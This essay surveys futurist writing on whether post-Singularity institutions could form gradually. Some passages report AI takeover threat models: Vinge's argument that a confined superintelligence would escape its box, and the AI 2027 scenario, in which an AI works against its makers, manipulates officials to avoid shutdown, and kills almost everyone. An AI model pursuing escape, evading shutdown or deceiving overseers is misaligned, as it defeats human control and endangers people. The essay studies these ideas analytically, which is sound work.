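# Whether the social structures of a post-Singularity world could emerge gradually before the Singularity

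## What post-Singularity structures are, and how an early form could be recognised

The technological Singularity is a supposed future point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that human affairs no longer continue as before. The word goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of technical progress as an approach to "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that many later writers have in mind. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) combined the two ideas in *Technological Singularity* and wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity arrived before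 2005 or after 2030.

Much of the debate since then concerns whether such a point will come, and when. A smaller body of writing describes the society that would follow: who or what would do the work, how people would get an income, what would count as one person, and who would rule. That society would have institutions that ours lacks. Could they form step by step while people are still the most intelligent beings, or could they form only once the Singularity happens?

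A company could run without staff if software found the customers, ordered the materials, set the prices, answered the complaints and decided what to sell next year. The owners, if they were people, would only receive the profit. This description does not mention superintelligence, meaning a system that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work. A firm could hand its bookkeeping to software one year and its purchasing the next, and nobody would notice a new kind of institution at any single step. But the last tenth of the work, such as judging what the firm should be for or dealing with a case nobody foresaw, may need a mind well beyond ours. The staffless company would then arrive only with the Singularity, and the earlier steps would have been ordinary office automation. Because the early steps look the same in both cases, telling them apart requires a precise definition of "Singularity"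 and an account of what would make an automated accounts department the beginning of something else.

### Three claims under one word

People have used the word "Singularity" inconsistently, and AI alignment researchers no longer use it much, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk. *Models of Singularity* (2011) lists several meanings, including accelerating growth, technology that improves itself, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Some writers, such as the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, have used it to mean a shift to new forms of organisation. In that sense, the new structures are the Singularity, so an early form of them would be an early part of it.

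The most useful sorting dates from 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen commented, and Vinge answered them. Hanson put the exchange online as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted comments by eight of the participants under the same title.

One of the eight was Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics. He complained that different authors meant different things by the word, and sometimes the same author did on different occasions, and he pulled apart three claims:

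- Verticality: technical progress becomes so fast that its curve looks almost vertical.
- Superintelligence: minds far beyond the human level come into existence. Bostrom (1997) had defined such a mind as one much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, social skills and general wisdom included, whatever hardware or tissue it runs on.
- Unpredictability: nobody beforehand can know what the world will be like afterwards.

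Vinge seemed to Bostrom to believe all of these claims. If progress went vertical and superintelligence arrived, but the result proved quite predictable, one could say either that there had been a Singularity but Vinge was mistaken about it, or that there had been no Singularity. Bostrom called the choice between these descriptions purely verbal, but worth clearing up so that people did not talk past each other.

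The choice of definition matters for early forms because Verticality concerns the speed of change. Institutions usually form slowly, because a court needs precedents and a currency needs people who trust it. If a century of change fits into a few months, institutions that society has not built before the steep part begins are unlikely to develop gradually afterwards. That shortens the period in which early forms could appear, but it does not make them impossible. In his 1998 replies, Vinge treated Verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence and denied that anything need become infinite.

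Superintelligence can serve as the dividing line between the pre- and post-Singularity worlds. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he considered superhuman minds the essence of the Singularity, and that without them the world would get a glut of technical riches it never properly absorbed. Bostrom agreed in the case of molecular manufacturing, which he thought would bring very fast progress but no Singularity without superintelligence, because the design problems would remain huge. On this definition, "before the Singularity" means before any system far surpasses people, and evidence can help show which of the predicted institutions need such a system to run and which need only something weaker and cheap.

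If the post-Singularity world is unpredictable, it may be impossible to say whether its social structures could emerge earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted Singularity thinking into three schools in an essay first published on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He observed that the schools' core claims support one another while their strong claims, including unpredictability, tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends a smooth growth curve past the arrival of superintelligence to predict the state of the world decades later cannot also hold that nothing after that arrival is knowable.

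### Whether anyone can describe the world afterwards

Vinge reported in 1993 that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". When they extrapolated carefully, they reached something unknowable in the near future. If they were right, nobody can list post-Singularity structures or recognise an early form of one, because recognising an early form requires some description of what it will become.

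Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had made Unpredictability part of the definition, and said that it tends to create a mental block. He pointed out that it is a strong claim, because it says we cannot know about the later world, not just that we happen to know little. Anyone convinced of that would have no reason to try to steer events, since no present action would have foreseeable results. He then offered some predictions. A superintelligence would probably start a wave of colonisation that spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. And since people will build the first superintelligence, their values may determine what it does with the world, so one could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and derive a possible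 future from each, an idea he called the track hypothesis.

The argument from values depends on the large assumption that the builders will give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom conceded that they might make a serious mistake. The argument from competition depends on less, and it is the one that matters for institutions. Bostrom also distinguished predicting a future from understanding what it would be like to live in it. Posthuman life could be as baffling to us as our lives are to goldfish, and people could still predict much of what posthumans did.

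Hanson disputed the goldfish analogy. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, a threshold humans have crossed. General language lets one mind describe another that is far more capable, and groups of people already understand and manage systems too complex for any single member. He expected our view of the future to become gradually less clear, as it always has, rather than end abruptly. In the mailing-list discussion that followed, held over two weeks in September (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney reached a similar conclusion. He argued that even insects have a working model of humans, at the coarse level where they model anything. For example, butterflies avoid large animals, and cockroaches thrive in kitchens. People might likewise draw simple, correct conclusions about beings whose thoughts they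 could never follow.

Vinge still had an intuition in favour of the strong claim but conceded that he had no decisive argument for it. He defended a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. He added that he liked to speculate about that world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

Even the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought useful prediction quite feasible, was not sure whether one could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve. By prediction he meant refusing to give every possible future the same probability. The examples he was confident about were limits from physics and computer science, such as the impossibility of signalling faster than light. Forecasts about institutions often fail even within our own society.

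This doubt is more serious for the present subject than the goldfish analogy. Bostrom's and Hanson's replies establish that we can in principle reason about the later world, but not that anyone has described its institutions correctly. A modest kind of forecast is still possible. It starts from a cause already at work, such as competition between firms, the low cost of copying software, or a government's need for revenue, and works out what follows if cheap machine intelligence removes the human limit on it. Bostrom's later essay *The Future of Humanity* takes much the same view of forecasting in general, granting that technical and social predictions are notoriously unreliable but calling it misguided to give them up.

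### Six structures that writers predict

A post-Singularity structure is a lasting way of organising production, income, membership or rule that writers expect in a society with superintelligence. Six such structures recur in the literature, and although some fit together, others conflict.

Machine-run firms and markets extend the idea of a company without staff. Alexander Chislenko, a futurist who took part in the 1998 exchange, was working on a model he called the Hypereconomy, in which independent software agents trade with one another while higher-level agents coordinate them and decide who owns which knowledge. Vinge mentioned a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth and competition is ruthless everywhere else. Vinge also noted that, in such an economy, the common argument that a technology will stall unless it is profitable raises the question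 of "just who (or what)" receives the profit.

Most texts that bear on income detached from work predict the loss of work but not the income. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher jobs until it caused "true technological unemployment", by which he meant a lasting loss of work rather than a shift of jobs between sectors. Armstrong and Sotala cite Hanson's 1994 forecast that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment among ordinary people if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. But unemployment becomes a social structure only when property or public payments regularly provide an income to people whose labour nobody buys.

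If machines could copy and merge minds, what counts as one person would change. Vinge asked what happens when pieces of an ego "can be copied and merged", and when self-awareness can grow or shrink to fit the problem. He counted these among the essential features of what he called strong superhumanity, a mind different in kind from ours rather than just faster. Much of law and custom assumes that one body holds one person for one lifetime. We would need to rethink contracts, votes, punishment and inheritance if one person could quickly become many.

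The idea of a state that no longer needs its citizens comes from Vinge's essay, in a passage on how badly things could go. Vinge cited the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler for the thought that, given what such technology can do, governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. Vinge used the remark to illustrate human extinction, but the reasoning also applies to a milder outcome. Rulers have depended on the people they rule for taxes, soldiers and administrators, which gives the population some power over them. A government that got all of these from machines could leave its citizens alive and comfortable and still have no practical reason to listen to them.

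Chislenko himself expected organisations to become shorter-lived, as low transaction costs and secure communication that carries a great deal of meaning dissolved large, nearly static systems. Transaction costs are the money and effort spent on finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing a deal. A permanent organisation spares its members from searching and bargaining afresh for each task, so they have less reason to stay together between tasks once searching and bargaining take almost no effort. Chislenko foresaw permanent bodies giving way to "teleological threads", chains of systems that create one another for a sequence of purposes and carry out each purpose with a temporary assembly of small specialised units. Vinge had sketched a similar idea in a 1996 essay, in which very large minds form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of merely human size.

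The last of the six, the singleton, is a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. The standard statement of the concept is Bostrom's "What is a Singleton?" (2006), which allows the authority to be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, provided that it can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. Bostrom's earlier mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (1998), explains that a singleton could contain any number of independent minds and that the concept implies no particular goal. A singleton might exist purely to let humans and posthumans pursue their own aims without coercion, but it would exclude waste on a global scale, such as a Darwinian race to grab the resources of space. In the same exchange, Chislenko hoped instead for a free-market "Society of Mind" and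 feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg".

*The Age of Em* (2016), a book by Hanson, shows how far such a forecast can be carried. Hanson assumes a single invention, the emulation of particular human brains on computers, and works out the consequences using standard economics and social science. Factories can then produce workers as fast as hardware, so wages fall to roughly the cost of running an emulation, or "em". Most ems descend from a few hundred people whom employers found especially productive. Ems copy themselves for jobs of a few hours, and each copy then ends or retires. The economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans no longer earn wages, and those who have investments live on them.

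Several of the six structures appear in this society, including the second half of the prediction about income. Yet an em is a human mind, fast and plentiful but no wiser than its original. If Hanson is right, cheap copying would be enough to produce machine-run production, incomes without work and copyable minds without superintelligence. This supports gradual arrival only in a limited sense, because brain emulation would itself be an enormous step and the book is about the world after it.

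### Telling an early form from a resemblance

An early form of a post-Singularity structure is a present arrangement that does part of that structure's job, in the same way, and could grow into it. Three tests follow from this definition. They are needed because something in the present will always look a little like something in a forecast, but a mere resemblance will usually fail at least one of them.

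One test of an early form is whether it does some of the same job as the full structure. The job is what the full structure does for the society around it, described without mentioning any technology. For example, a staffless company's job is to make things or provide services and sell them at a profit. A present arrangement that does even a small part of this passes the test.

*The same means.* To pass this test, an early form must work through the same cause as the later structure. A state pension serves the right function, because it gives people an income without work. But where today's workers fund it from their wages, it depends on human labour as heavily as a wage does, though indirectly. A pension funded from the profits of automated production would pass, even though the pensioner would receive it in the same way.

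*Growth without human labour.* One test is how many more hours people would have to work if the arrangement doubled its output. The count has to include everyone, even contractors who check the software's decisions and the staff of any supplier that does the difficult part out of view. If human hours also double, the supply of people limits the arrangement, and it only resembles a post-Singularity structure. If they stay flat, it can keep growing after people have stopped being the main source of work. Results will often fall in between, and they may change as the arrangement takes on harder cases.

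A shell company is easy to rule out as an early form of the company without staff. It has an address, a bank account and no employees, but it produces nothing. It only holds assets or moves money, and lawyers and accountants employed elsewhere do that work.

Silicon Valley is a harder case. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan described how companies there rise, dissolve and recombine their parts, and suggested that Chislenko's temporary assemblies could already be found there. The job matches, since both bring scattered abilities together for a project beyond any one member's grasp and release them afterwards. The means match in part. Sullivan credited reliable contracts, general trust, literacy and a working price system, all of which lower transaction costs, the cause Chislenko named. But Chislenko's units are small specialised systems that others create for the purpose, while Sullivan's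 are people with careers, who need persuading. The Silicon Valley of 1998 fails on growth, because a new firm had to find people to work in it, usually by taking them from another firm.

Sullivan would probably have rejected that verdict. He thought that direct links between minds would change individuals enormously but would hardly change the type of process that operates above the level of the individual. Anyone who believes that the organisation is itself the superhuman thing will find it arbitrary to disqualify it for having people inside, so the growth test is not neutral between all views. The reason to keep the test is that five of the six forecasts describe structures that are new because they don't need human work, and an arrangement that cannot spread without recruiting more people has not begun to acquire that feature.

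The singleton is the exception, because a world government staffed entirely by human officials would meet Bostrom's definition. A singleton could therefore in principle arise before superintelligence and without depending on it. A better test for this structure is whether the authority could extend its reach without needing the consent and daily cooperation of ever more people.

The table below pairs each structure with a possible early form. Judging whether any of these qualifies requires evidence about firms, work and government in 2026.

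| Structure | Full form | Candidate early form |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-run firms and markets | Machines do all the work and management of firms and trade with one another | A business in which AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools) handle sales, purchasing and service under a few human supervisors |
| Income detached from work | Most people live on property or public payments that machine production funds | A public fund that pays every resident a share of profits from automated industry |
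| Copyable and mergeable minds | One mind becomes many, and many become one, as the task requires | An AI model that runs as thousands of simultaneous copies and pools what they learn |
| States that no longer need citizens | Machines supply a government's revenue, administration and armed force | Software and drones that take over the tasks of tax officials, clerks and soldiers |
| Temporary organisations | Small specialised units assemble for one purpose and then disperse | A team of AI agents that forms for a single project and dissolves when it ends |
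| Singleton | One authority at the highest level settles the main questions of world order | An international body that can enforce a single rule, for example on a dangerous technology, against every state |

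## The view that such structures can come only after a sudden break

If superintelligence appeared within days of the first machine to match human intelligence, nobody would have time to build new institutions in between. Several of the writers who gave the Singularity its modern meaning expected something like this. In their view, a present social structure may resemble a later one but cannot develop into it, because a sudden break separates the two.

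### Vinge's runaway

Vinge based his 1993 argument on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can simulate possible solutions in their heads, which for many problems is thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind running such simulations much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and that research would speed up accordingly once such a mind directed it.

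Research can produce better researchers, so faster progress would bring still more intelligent minds, each after a shorter wait than the last. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then less than two years, however many redesigns there are. In general, if the first redesign takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total stays below T/(1 − r) as long as r is less than 1. If r equals 1, the machines improve at a steady pace, and if r is greater than 1, their improvement slows down. Vinge gave no estimate of r and wrote only that he saw no reason why the process should not feed on itself. Hanson objected in 1998 that designers use up the easy improvements first, which would increase r.

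The old rules fail last, and Vinge thought this might happen "in the blink of an eye". The event that triggers it would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might believe they were only adjusting a few parameters. The human era could end a month or two later, or a day or two later.

Existing institutions might still survive if they could keep the new mind as a tool. Drexler had proposed confining such machines so that people could examine their output and use it safely. Vinge compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He argued that building rules into the machine would not help either, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the more dangerous design.

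The argument so far concerns speed, but a fast mind might still want contracts and courts. Vinge expected a different kind of society because he thought the later minds would differ from ours in more than speed. He argued that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would not produce a human insight, and that most speculation about superintelligence mistakenly imagined only faster minds. He also thought our ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds joined by narrow channels such as speech. Minds that can merge and divide would fit those ideas as poorly as they would fit present law.

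Vinge was less consistent about the timing. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05*, contrasted a "hard takeoff" of days or hours with a "soft takeoff" of years, which might allow time to plan and build good relations with the new minds. Vinge (2008), in *Signs of the singularity*, leaned towards the hard version. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on the rise of humans and partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which in 2003 spread across the internet in minutes. But the worm only had to copy itself onto computers that were already running. Its speed shows how fast a program can take over machines, and is weak evidence of how fast anything could replace a tax system or a supply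 chain.

Two years later, Vinge's position had changed again. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he compared the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, and expected as much variety and change within decades. Decades are long enough for institutions to form, so whether Vinge supports the idea of a sudden break depends on which of his works is cited.

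### Why norms might not carry over

Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 exchange allows for a slow period but reaches the same conclusion. He divided the Singularity into two phases. The first, "Horizon", begins when a mind that surpasses people, perhaps in only one area, starts to complicate history. Progress accelerates, wealth rises unevenly, social order breaks down, and new weapons make nuclear war look sane by comparison. This phase can last a generation and ends when somebody writes an AI that can improve its own design. Yudkowsky thought this "seed" could start well below human ability. The second phase, "Transcend", is the AI's runaway self-improvement, which he thought might take a fraction of a second.

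A generation of upheaval would surely produce new institutions, but Yudkowsky argued that they would not last. Every social norm, he argued, traces back through a long chain of causes to evolution, the physics of everyday objects, or game theory among mortals (the logic of how people with different aims deal with one another). He thought none of these would still hold. A superintelligence could override whatever evolution had determined, and it could take apart ordinary matter, which he considered hideously wasteful, and rebuild it for computing. He also doubted that there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one separate agent.

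Yudkowsky offered a test for any claim about life after the Singularity: you must be able to program the argument into an AI that starts with no assumptions. For example, people keep property rules because most things are scarce and different owners want different uses for them. An AI without assumptions could follow that reasoning, but it would have grounds to adopt the rules only if scarcity and rival owners remained. The test helps guard against assuming that familiar arrangements will survive, but it does not prove that their causes will vanish, and Yudkowsky put the points about game theory as questions. Some scarcity would remain because even a superintelligence would have a finite amount of matter within reach at any given time, and rivalry would remain if several such minds existed.

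Taken together, the two arguments support an inference about institutions. The goals and powers of the first superintelligence settle the new order, so the institutions that came before predict little about it. The inference needs three assumptions:

- One system gets so far ahead that no rival can check it.
- It can remake production and government without needing people's lasting cooperation.
- Its goals do not come from the institutions around it.

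If the lead is small, bargaining between rivals matters again, as does much of the game theory that Yudkowsky set aside. If the system needs human labour or permission, it has to work through existing firms and governments. If it takes its goals from its makers, their institutions may strongly influence what it builds.

### The recent versions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose precisely what such a system will want. They conclude that a superintelligence made this way would pursue aims nobody intended, and that humanity would die as a result. In 1998 Yudkowsky had welcomed the runaway because he thought superintelligent minds would work out what is good better than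 we can. He has since reversed that judgement. His view of institutions has hardly changed, since according to the book humanity would die whether its society was just or unjust.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed picture. This month-by-month scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and a superintelligence in December. The scenario has two endings. In the one where the race continues, most of the structures predicted by writers appear, and the table shows whether each appears before or after that December.

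| Structure | Before superintelligence | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-run firms | 250,000 AI copies, organised into divisions with managers, do most of the research inside OpenBrain | In 2028 AI plans special economic zones, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year |
| Income detached from work | Job training and unemployment insurance | A lavish basic income by late 2029 |
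| Copyable and mergeable minds | 400,000 copies of one model share a memory bank | The collective lives through a century of its own history in six months |
| States that no longer need citizens | Officials and managers sit on a joint committee that oversees OpenBrain | Leaders only act out their jobs, and AI runs much of the military |
| Singleton | The United States and China race each other | One AI replaces both countries' systems and has no rival |

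Outside the company, little has changed by the end of 2027. AI has taken some jobs and created others, and firms have almost stopped hiring new programmers. One American in ten regards an AI as a close friend, and protesters have marched in Washington. But people still earn wages, pay taxes and elect governments. The ways people get their income and are governed change only after the break, as the discontinuity view predicts.

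Inside OpenBrain, by contrast, the AI workforce amounts to a corporation within the corporation by June 2027. Removing every human researcher would slow the work by half, a large loss, but any ordinary laboratory would lose far more without its staff. The AI workforce does part of the job of a firm with no human staff, by the same means, and it can expand by running more copies. It therefore meets the tests for an early form of such a firm about six months before superintelligence, even though the story was written by people who expect a very fast takeoff.

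The calm outside OpenBrain depends on two assumptions of the plot. The first is that the company keeps its best systems for its own research and gives the public nothing comparable until July, when it releases a cheaper model. The second is the pace. *AI 2027* calls its timing for 2027 roughly a median guess and says the same progress could plausibly go five times faster or take up to five times longer. Five years with cheap artificial office workers on sale would give parliaments, courts and employers time to respond, and the right-hand column of the table might start to fill before the break. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and accepted that a detailed hypothesis can be worth setting out even when it is unlikely. The scenario shows that superintelligence could come before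 most social change without contradiction, but it cannot show that this order is probable.

The old institutions survive for a while after the break. The superintelligence in *AI 2027* could attempt a coup in December 2027, but people might be able to switch it off, so it works through the political establishment instead. It advises officials, trades favours and asks for permits. It stops relying on human cooperation only in 2030, when it kills almost everyone. Existing institutions therefore affect how the superintelligence proceeds for more than two years, but they don't affect the outcome.

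### Symptoms beforehand

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), presented at a NASA symposium, lists several signs that would precede the Singularity. As automation took over higher-level jobs, truly productive work would belong to an ever smaller elite. Other creative people would have the same difficulty imagining the future that science-fiction writers already had. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon be commonplace. Vinge wrote that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and now it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he joked that his own imagination might be fading. If no Singularity were coming, he expected hardware improvement to level off because nobody could automate the design work it required.

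By 2010 he was saying explicitly that people knew no more than before about the world after the Singularity, because its leading minds would be beyond them, but that the run-up to it was a "more tractable question". That is a real concession to anyone looking for early forms of post-Singularity social structures, provided that the symptoms in the run-up are more than warnings.

Faster ideas are only a warning. They perform none of the functions of a post-Singularity structure, and a society could have them for centuries without changing how it produces things or who rules it. The same is true of novelists' difficulty in imagining the future. Automation of skilled work is harder to classify. The tools Vinge named in 1993, symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design, did part of an engineer's job, but each copy needed an engineer to run it, so they did not let output grow without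 more human labour. If the elite he described shrank to nothing, however, production would need no staff, and the later stages of that decline would be early forms of such production. Automation can therefore develop gradually from a symptom into an early form. This happens when output starts to grow without more people.

Intelligence amplification, Vinge's name for raising human ability through better tools and networks, makes it even harder to separate what comes before the Singularity from what comes after. He thought it might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, and said it was already under way without most of its developers noticing. He proposed treating a well-connected team as a combined organism with its own rules of order, and thought the internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. If the Singularity comes through amplification,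 the early network is a small version of what comes later, and Vinge allowed in 2010 that amplification could proceed gradually. But he also said that the human side of such a network is limited to a few billion people, however good the connections, while the machine side has far more room to grow.

### Small causes and the choice of track

Vinge accepted that if the first superintelligence determines everything that follows, whatever shapes it matters a great deal. He argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity, but that people are free to set its initial conditions, and he compared this to the small things that start even the largest avalanche. He added that the right nudge may not be obvious. By 2010 he was more hopeful, and thought that people and their near-term enhancements could keep up with early events and perhaps influence them.

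Bostrom's track hypothesis offers a mechanism for the comparison. It holds that the values of a superintelligence's makers determine which of a fairly small number of futures comes about. Each value defines an end state, the arrangement of matter that contains the most of what is valued. A superintelligence would have the technology to move the world towards this state and no reason to abandon its basic values. Bostrom rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being must rebel and choose a worthier goal. It could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, although it is hard to see why anyone would build it to do so.

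The outcome of *AI 2027* also depends on a choice by the makers. Its two endings diverge when an oversight committee, newly set up by the government, decides whether to keep using a model that may be working against its makers. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down and reassess. According to a note to the other ending, the machines there gain the power to shape all later generations, while in the slowdown ending the committee holds that power.

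An institution such as the committee can shape later social structures without being an early form of them. Defenders of the sudden break can therefore grant that initial conditions are decisive and still deny that the later structures begin to form now. Their position is weaker if the makers of a superintelligence want to preserve existing institutions. A state could build the first superintelligence and instruct it to preserve the constitution, the courts and the existing distribution of property. If the superintelligence kept to that instruction, one could predict a great deal about the new order from the old institutions, however abrupt the takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this conclusion only because they deny that anyone using present methods could make a superintelligence keep to such an instruction.

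## The view that they arrive through ordinary growth and adoption

Many writers think a post-Singularity society would grow out of ordinary business, because even a very capable machine would have to earn money, find partners and work within existing offices, factories and laws. They reject the assumption, central to the case for a sudden break, that a superintelligence could remake production and government without people's lasting cooperation. Some of them expect the result to be as strange as anything Vinge imagined, while others expect a richer version of the present.

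### How adoption could build a new institution

Their accounts share a cycle in which someone sells a partial capability, firms reorganise around it, law and custom adjust, and sales in the larger market then fund the next capability.

For example, a software company might offer a car insurer a program that estimates repair costs from photographs. The program does only part of an assessor's job, but it is cheap, so the insurer buys it. The insurer then stops sending people to look at ordinary dents, closes some local offices and keeps a few assessors for disputed cases. A court decides who is liable when the program wrongly refuses a claim, the regulator starts asking for records, and customers come to expect an answer within a minute. The software company uses its added revenue to develop a program that also negotiates with the garage, and the insurer buys that too.

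After enough rounds of automation, the claims department has no staff, although nobody planned this. Each round leaves something the next one needs, such as a legal precedent, a store of past decisions or managers who know how to supervise software. If the cycle works this way, the half-automated department is an early form of the one without staff.

The cycle works only if every intermediate stage pays for itself. If a half-automated department cost more to run than either a human or a fully automated one, no insurer would keep it, and the change would have to come in a single jump or not at all. The cycle also best suits structures that can be bought a little at a time. A firm can buy machine labour, copies of a model or a temporary team of AI agents this way, and a government can do the same for its tax office. But nobody sells a singleton or income detached from work. Growth and adoption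 can supply the money and tools for those two structures, but creating them also requires political action.

### A surge instead of a Singularity

Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, gave an early version of this view in the 1998 exchange. He did not doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly, and whether everything would change within days or weeks if it did. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not yet used it to create anything smarter. He argued that a machine that merely thought faster would have no better ideas about intelligence than they do, and that a community of researchers can match much of its speed by dividing up the work.

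More's doubt about the speed of change matters most for institutions, because it applies even if superintelligence arrives suddenly. To change the world, it would need plenty of money and help from people, companies and other machines. It would have to run experiments, wait for the results, and mostly work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. More noted that companies had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to redesign their processes. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress faster than people are used to but nowhere near vertical.

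The size of the surge would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. In More's view, one or a few would hardly speed up the whole economy. He thought the most likely route to superintelligence was a closer integration of people and machines, which could spread quickly. He added that physical change would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came first.

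The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point in mathematical terms. He wrote that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, meaning that a solution that would run off to infinity can stay finite if the equation includes a drag that grows fast enough. A weak drag only delays the runaway. The resistance Benford had in mind came from equipment failures, power failures and other people. He thought most of humanity would take no part in the Singularity and would barely be aware of it. The few who went ahead would still have to protect themselves from the envy of the rest, and could command physical power only by dealing with them.

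Vinge disagreed. He thought the advanced minds would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on those who stayed behind. His reply and More's exception concern the same weak point, which is that dependence on existing firms and workers slows a superintelligence only while the dependence lasts. A robot industry that could build and run itself would end it.

Hanson's objection was about growth. He argued that designers use up the easy improvements first, and gave several examples. Teachers cover the most valuable concepts early, so later years of schooling add less to productivity. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Engineers got far better tools, but their design tasks also became harder, so Moore's law, the regular increase in the power of computer chips, did not speed up. Hanson added that a smarter or faster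 worker makes some kinds of production cheaper once, which causes a single jump in output but does not make it grow faster afterwards.

These examples show that smarter designers need not bring ever faster progress. But the designers in these examples could not multiply at will, and Hanson himself expected a spurt of growth once minds could reproduce faster than biology permits. Diminishing returns may therefore limit how intelligent machines become without limiting how many there are, and a company without human staff probably needs many machines more than it needs very intelligent ones.

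### When technology spreads too slowly

Gradual change could still leave most people behind. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who took part in the exchange, said that if new technology accumulates faster than it spreads, differences between groups grow, and one small group might become technologically dominant. The new social structures would then exist in only a few places rather than emerging everywhere together.

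The leaders' advantage depends on both how fast technology improves and how long it takes to spread. Suppose the leaders' technology improves by a factor of k each year and reaches everyone else L years later. The leaders are then k^L times ahead. With growth of 3 per cent a year and a delay of 20 years, they are about 1.8 times ahead. If technology doubled every year, the same delay would put them about a million times ahead, and keeping the gap at 1.8 would require each advance to reach everyone else within about ten months. For everyone to go through a faster transition together, technology has to spread proportionally faster too.

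Sandberg saw reasons to think these structures might emerge through ordinary growth and adoption. Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost only the rich had one, but by 1998 it was no longer a status symbol. Newer technologies seemed to be spreading faster than earlier ones. Leaders also gain from trade with less advanced groups, and published research lets latecomers catch up cheaply. A small group would struggle to get ahead in every field at once because it would lack the specialists, and hiring them would make it a large group. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely is somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy in size.

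That last argument depends on the assumption that specialists are people. A laboratory that could run a million copies of a model, each trained in a different field, might have the expertise of a small nation without its population.

Vinge expected geography to matter less. Something like a third world might be scattered through every country, perhaps city block by city block, with acute social strain. He also thought new technologies would be so superior and easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. This would speed up the cycle, but the owners of the old infrastructure might see it as an enormous disaster. Such forced adoption leaves law and custom little time to adjust.

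### Altman's gentle Singularity

The best-known recent statement of the view comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had started and that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He argued that people are amazed when AI can write a paragraph, soon wonder when it will write a novel, and come to treat each advance as routine.

Altman predicted that by 2030 one person would get much more done than in 2020. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but people would find new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution. They would keep one advantage over AI, which is that people care what other people think and do and don't care much about machines. The world would become so much richer, so quickly, that people could seriously consider policies they never could before, though he did not name any. Society probably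 would not adopt a new social contract all at once, but after a few decades the gradual changes would have "amounted to something big".

Altman's mechanism adds feedback loops to the adoption cycle. The economic value of AI pays for more data centres, which run more powerful systems. Present AI tools already help researchers build better ones, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. He also imagined a first million humanoid robots, made by conventional means, that could then run the entire supply chain and build more robots, chip factories and data centres.

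This prediction is hard to reconcile with Altman's claim that the transition will be gentle. Max More expected a surge rather than a Singularity because a superintelligence would have to wait for slow physical industry, and Altman's robots would remove most of that wait. A smooth curve can also be steep, so Altman's description of progress as "one smooth curve" doesn't show that the change will be gentle. If capability doubles every year and a law takes five years to take effect, the systems it covers will by then be 32 times as capable as when it was proposed.

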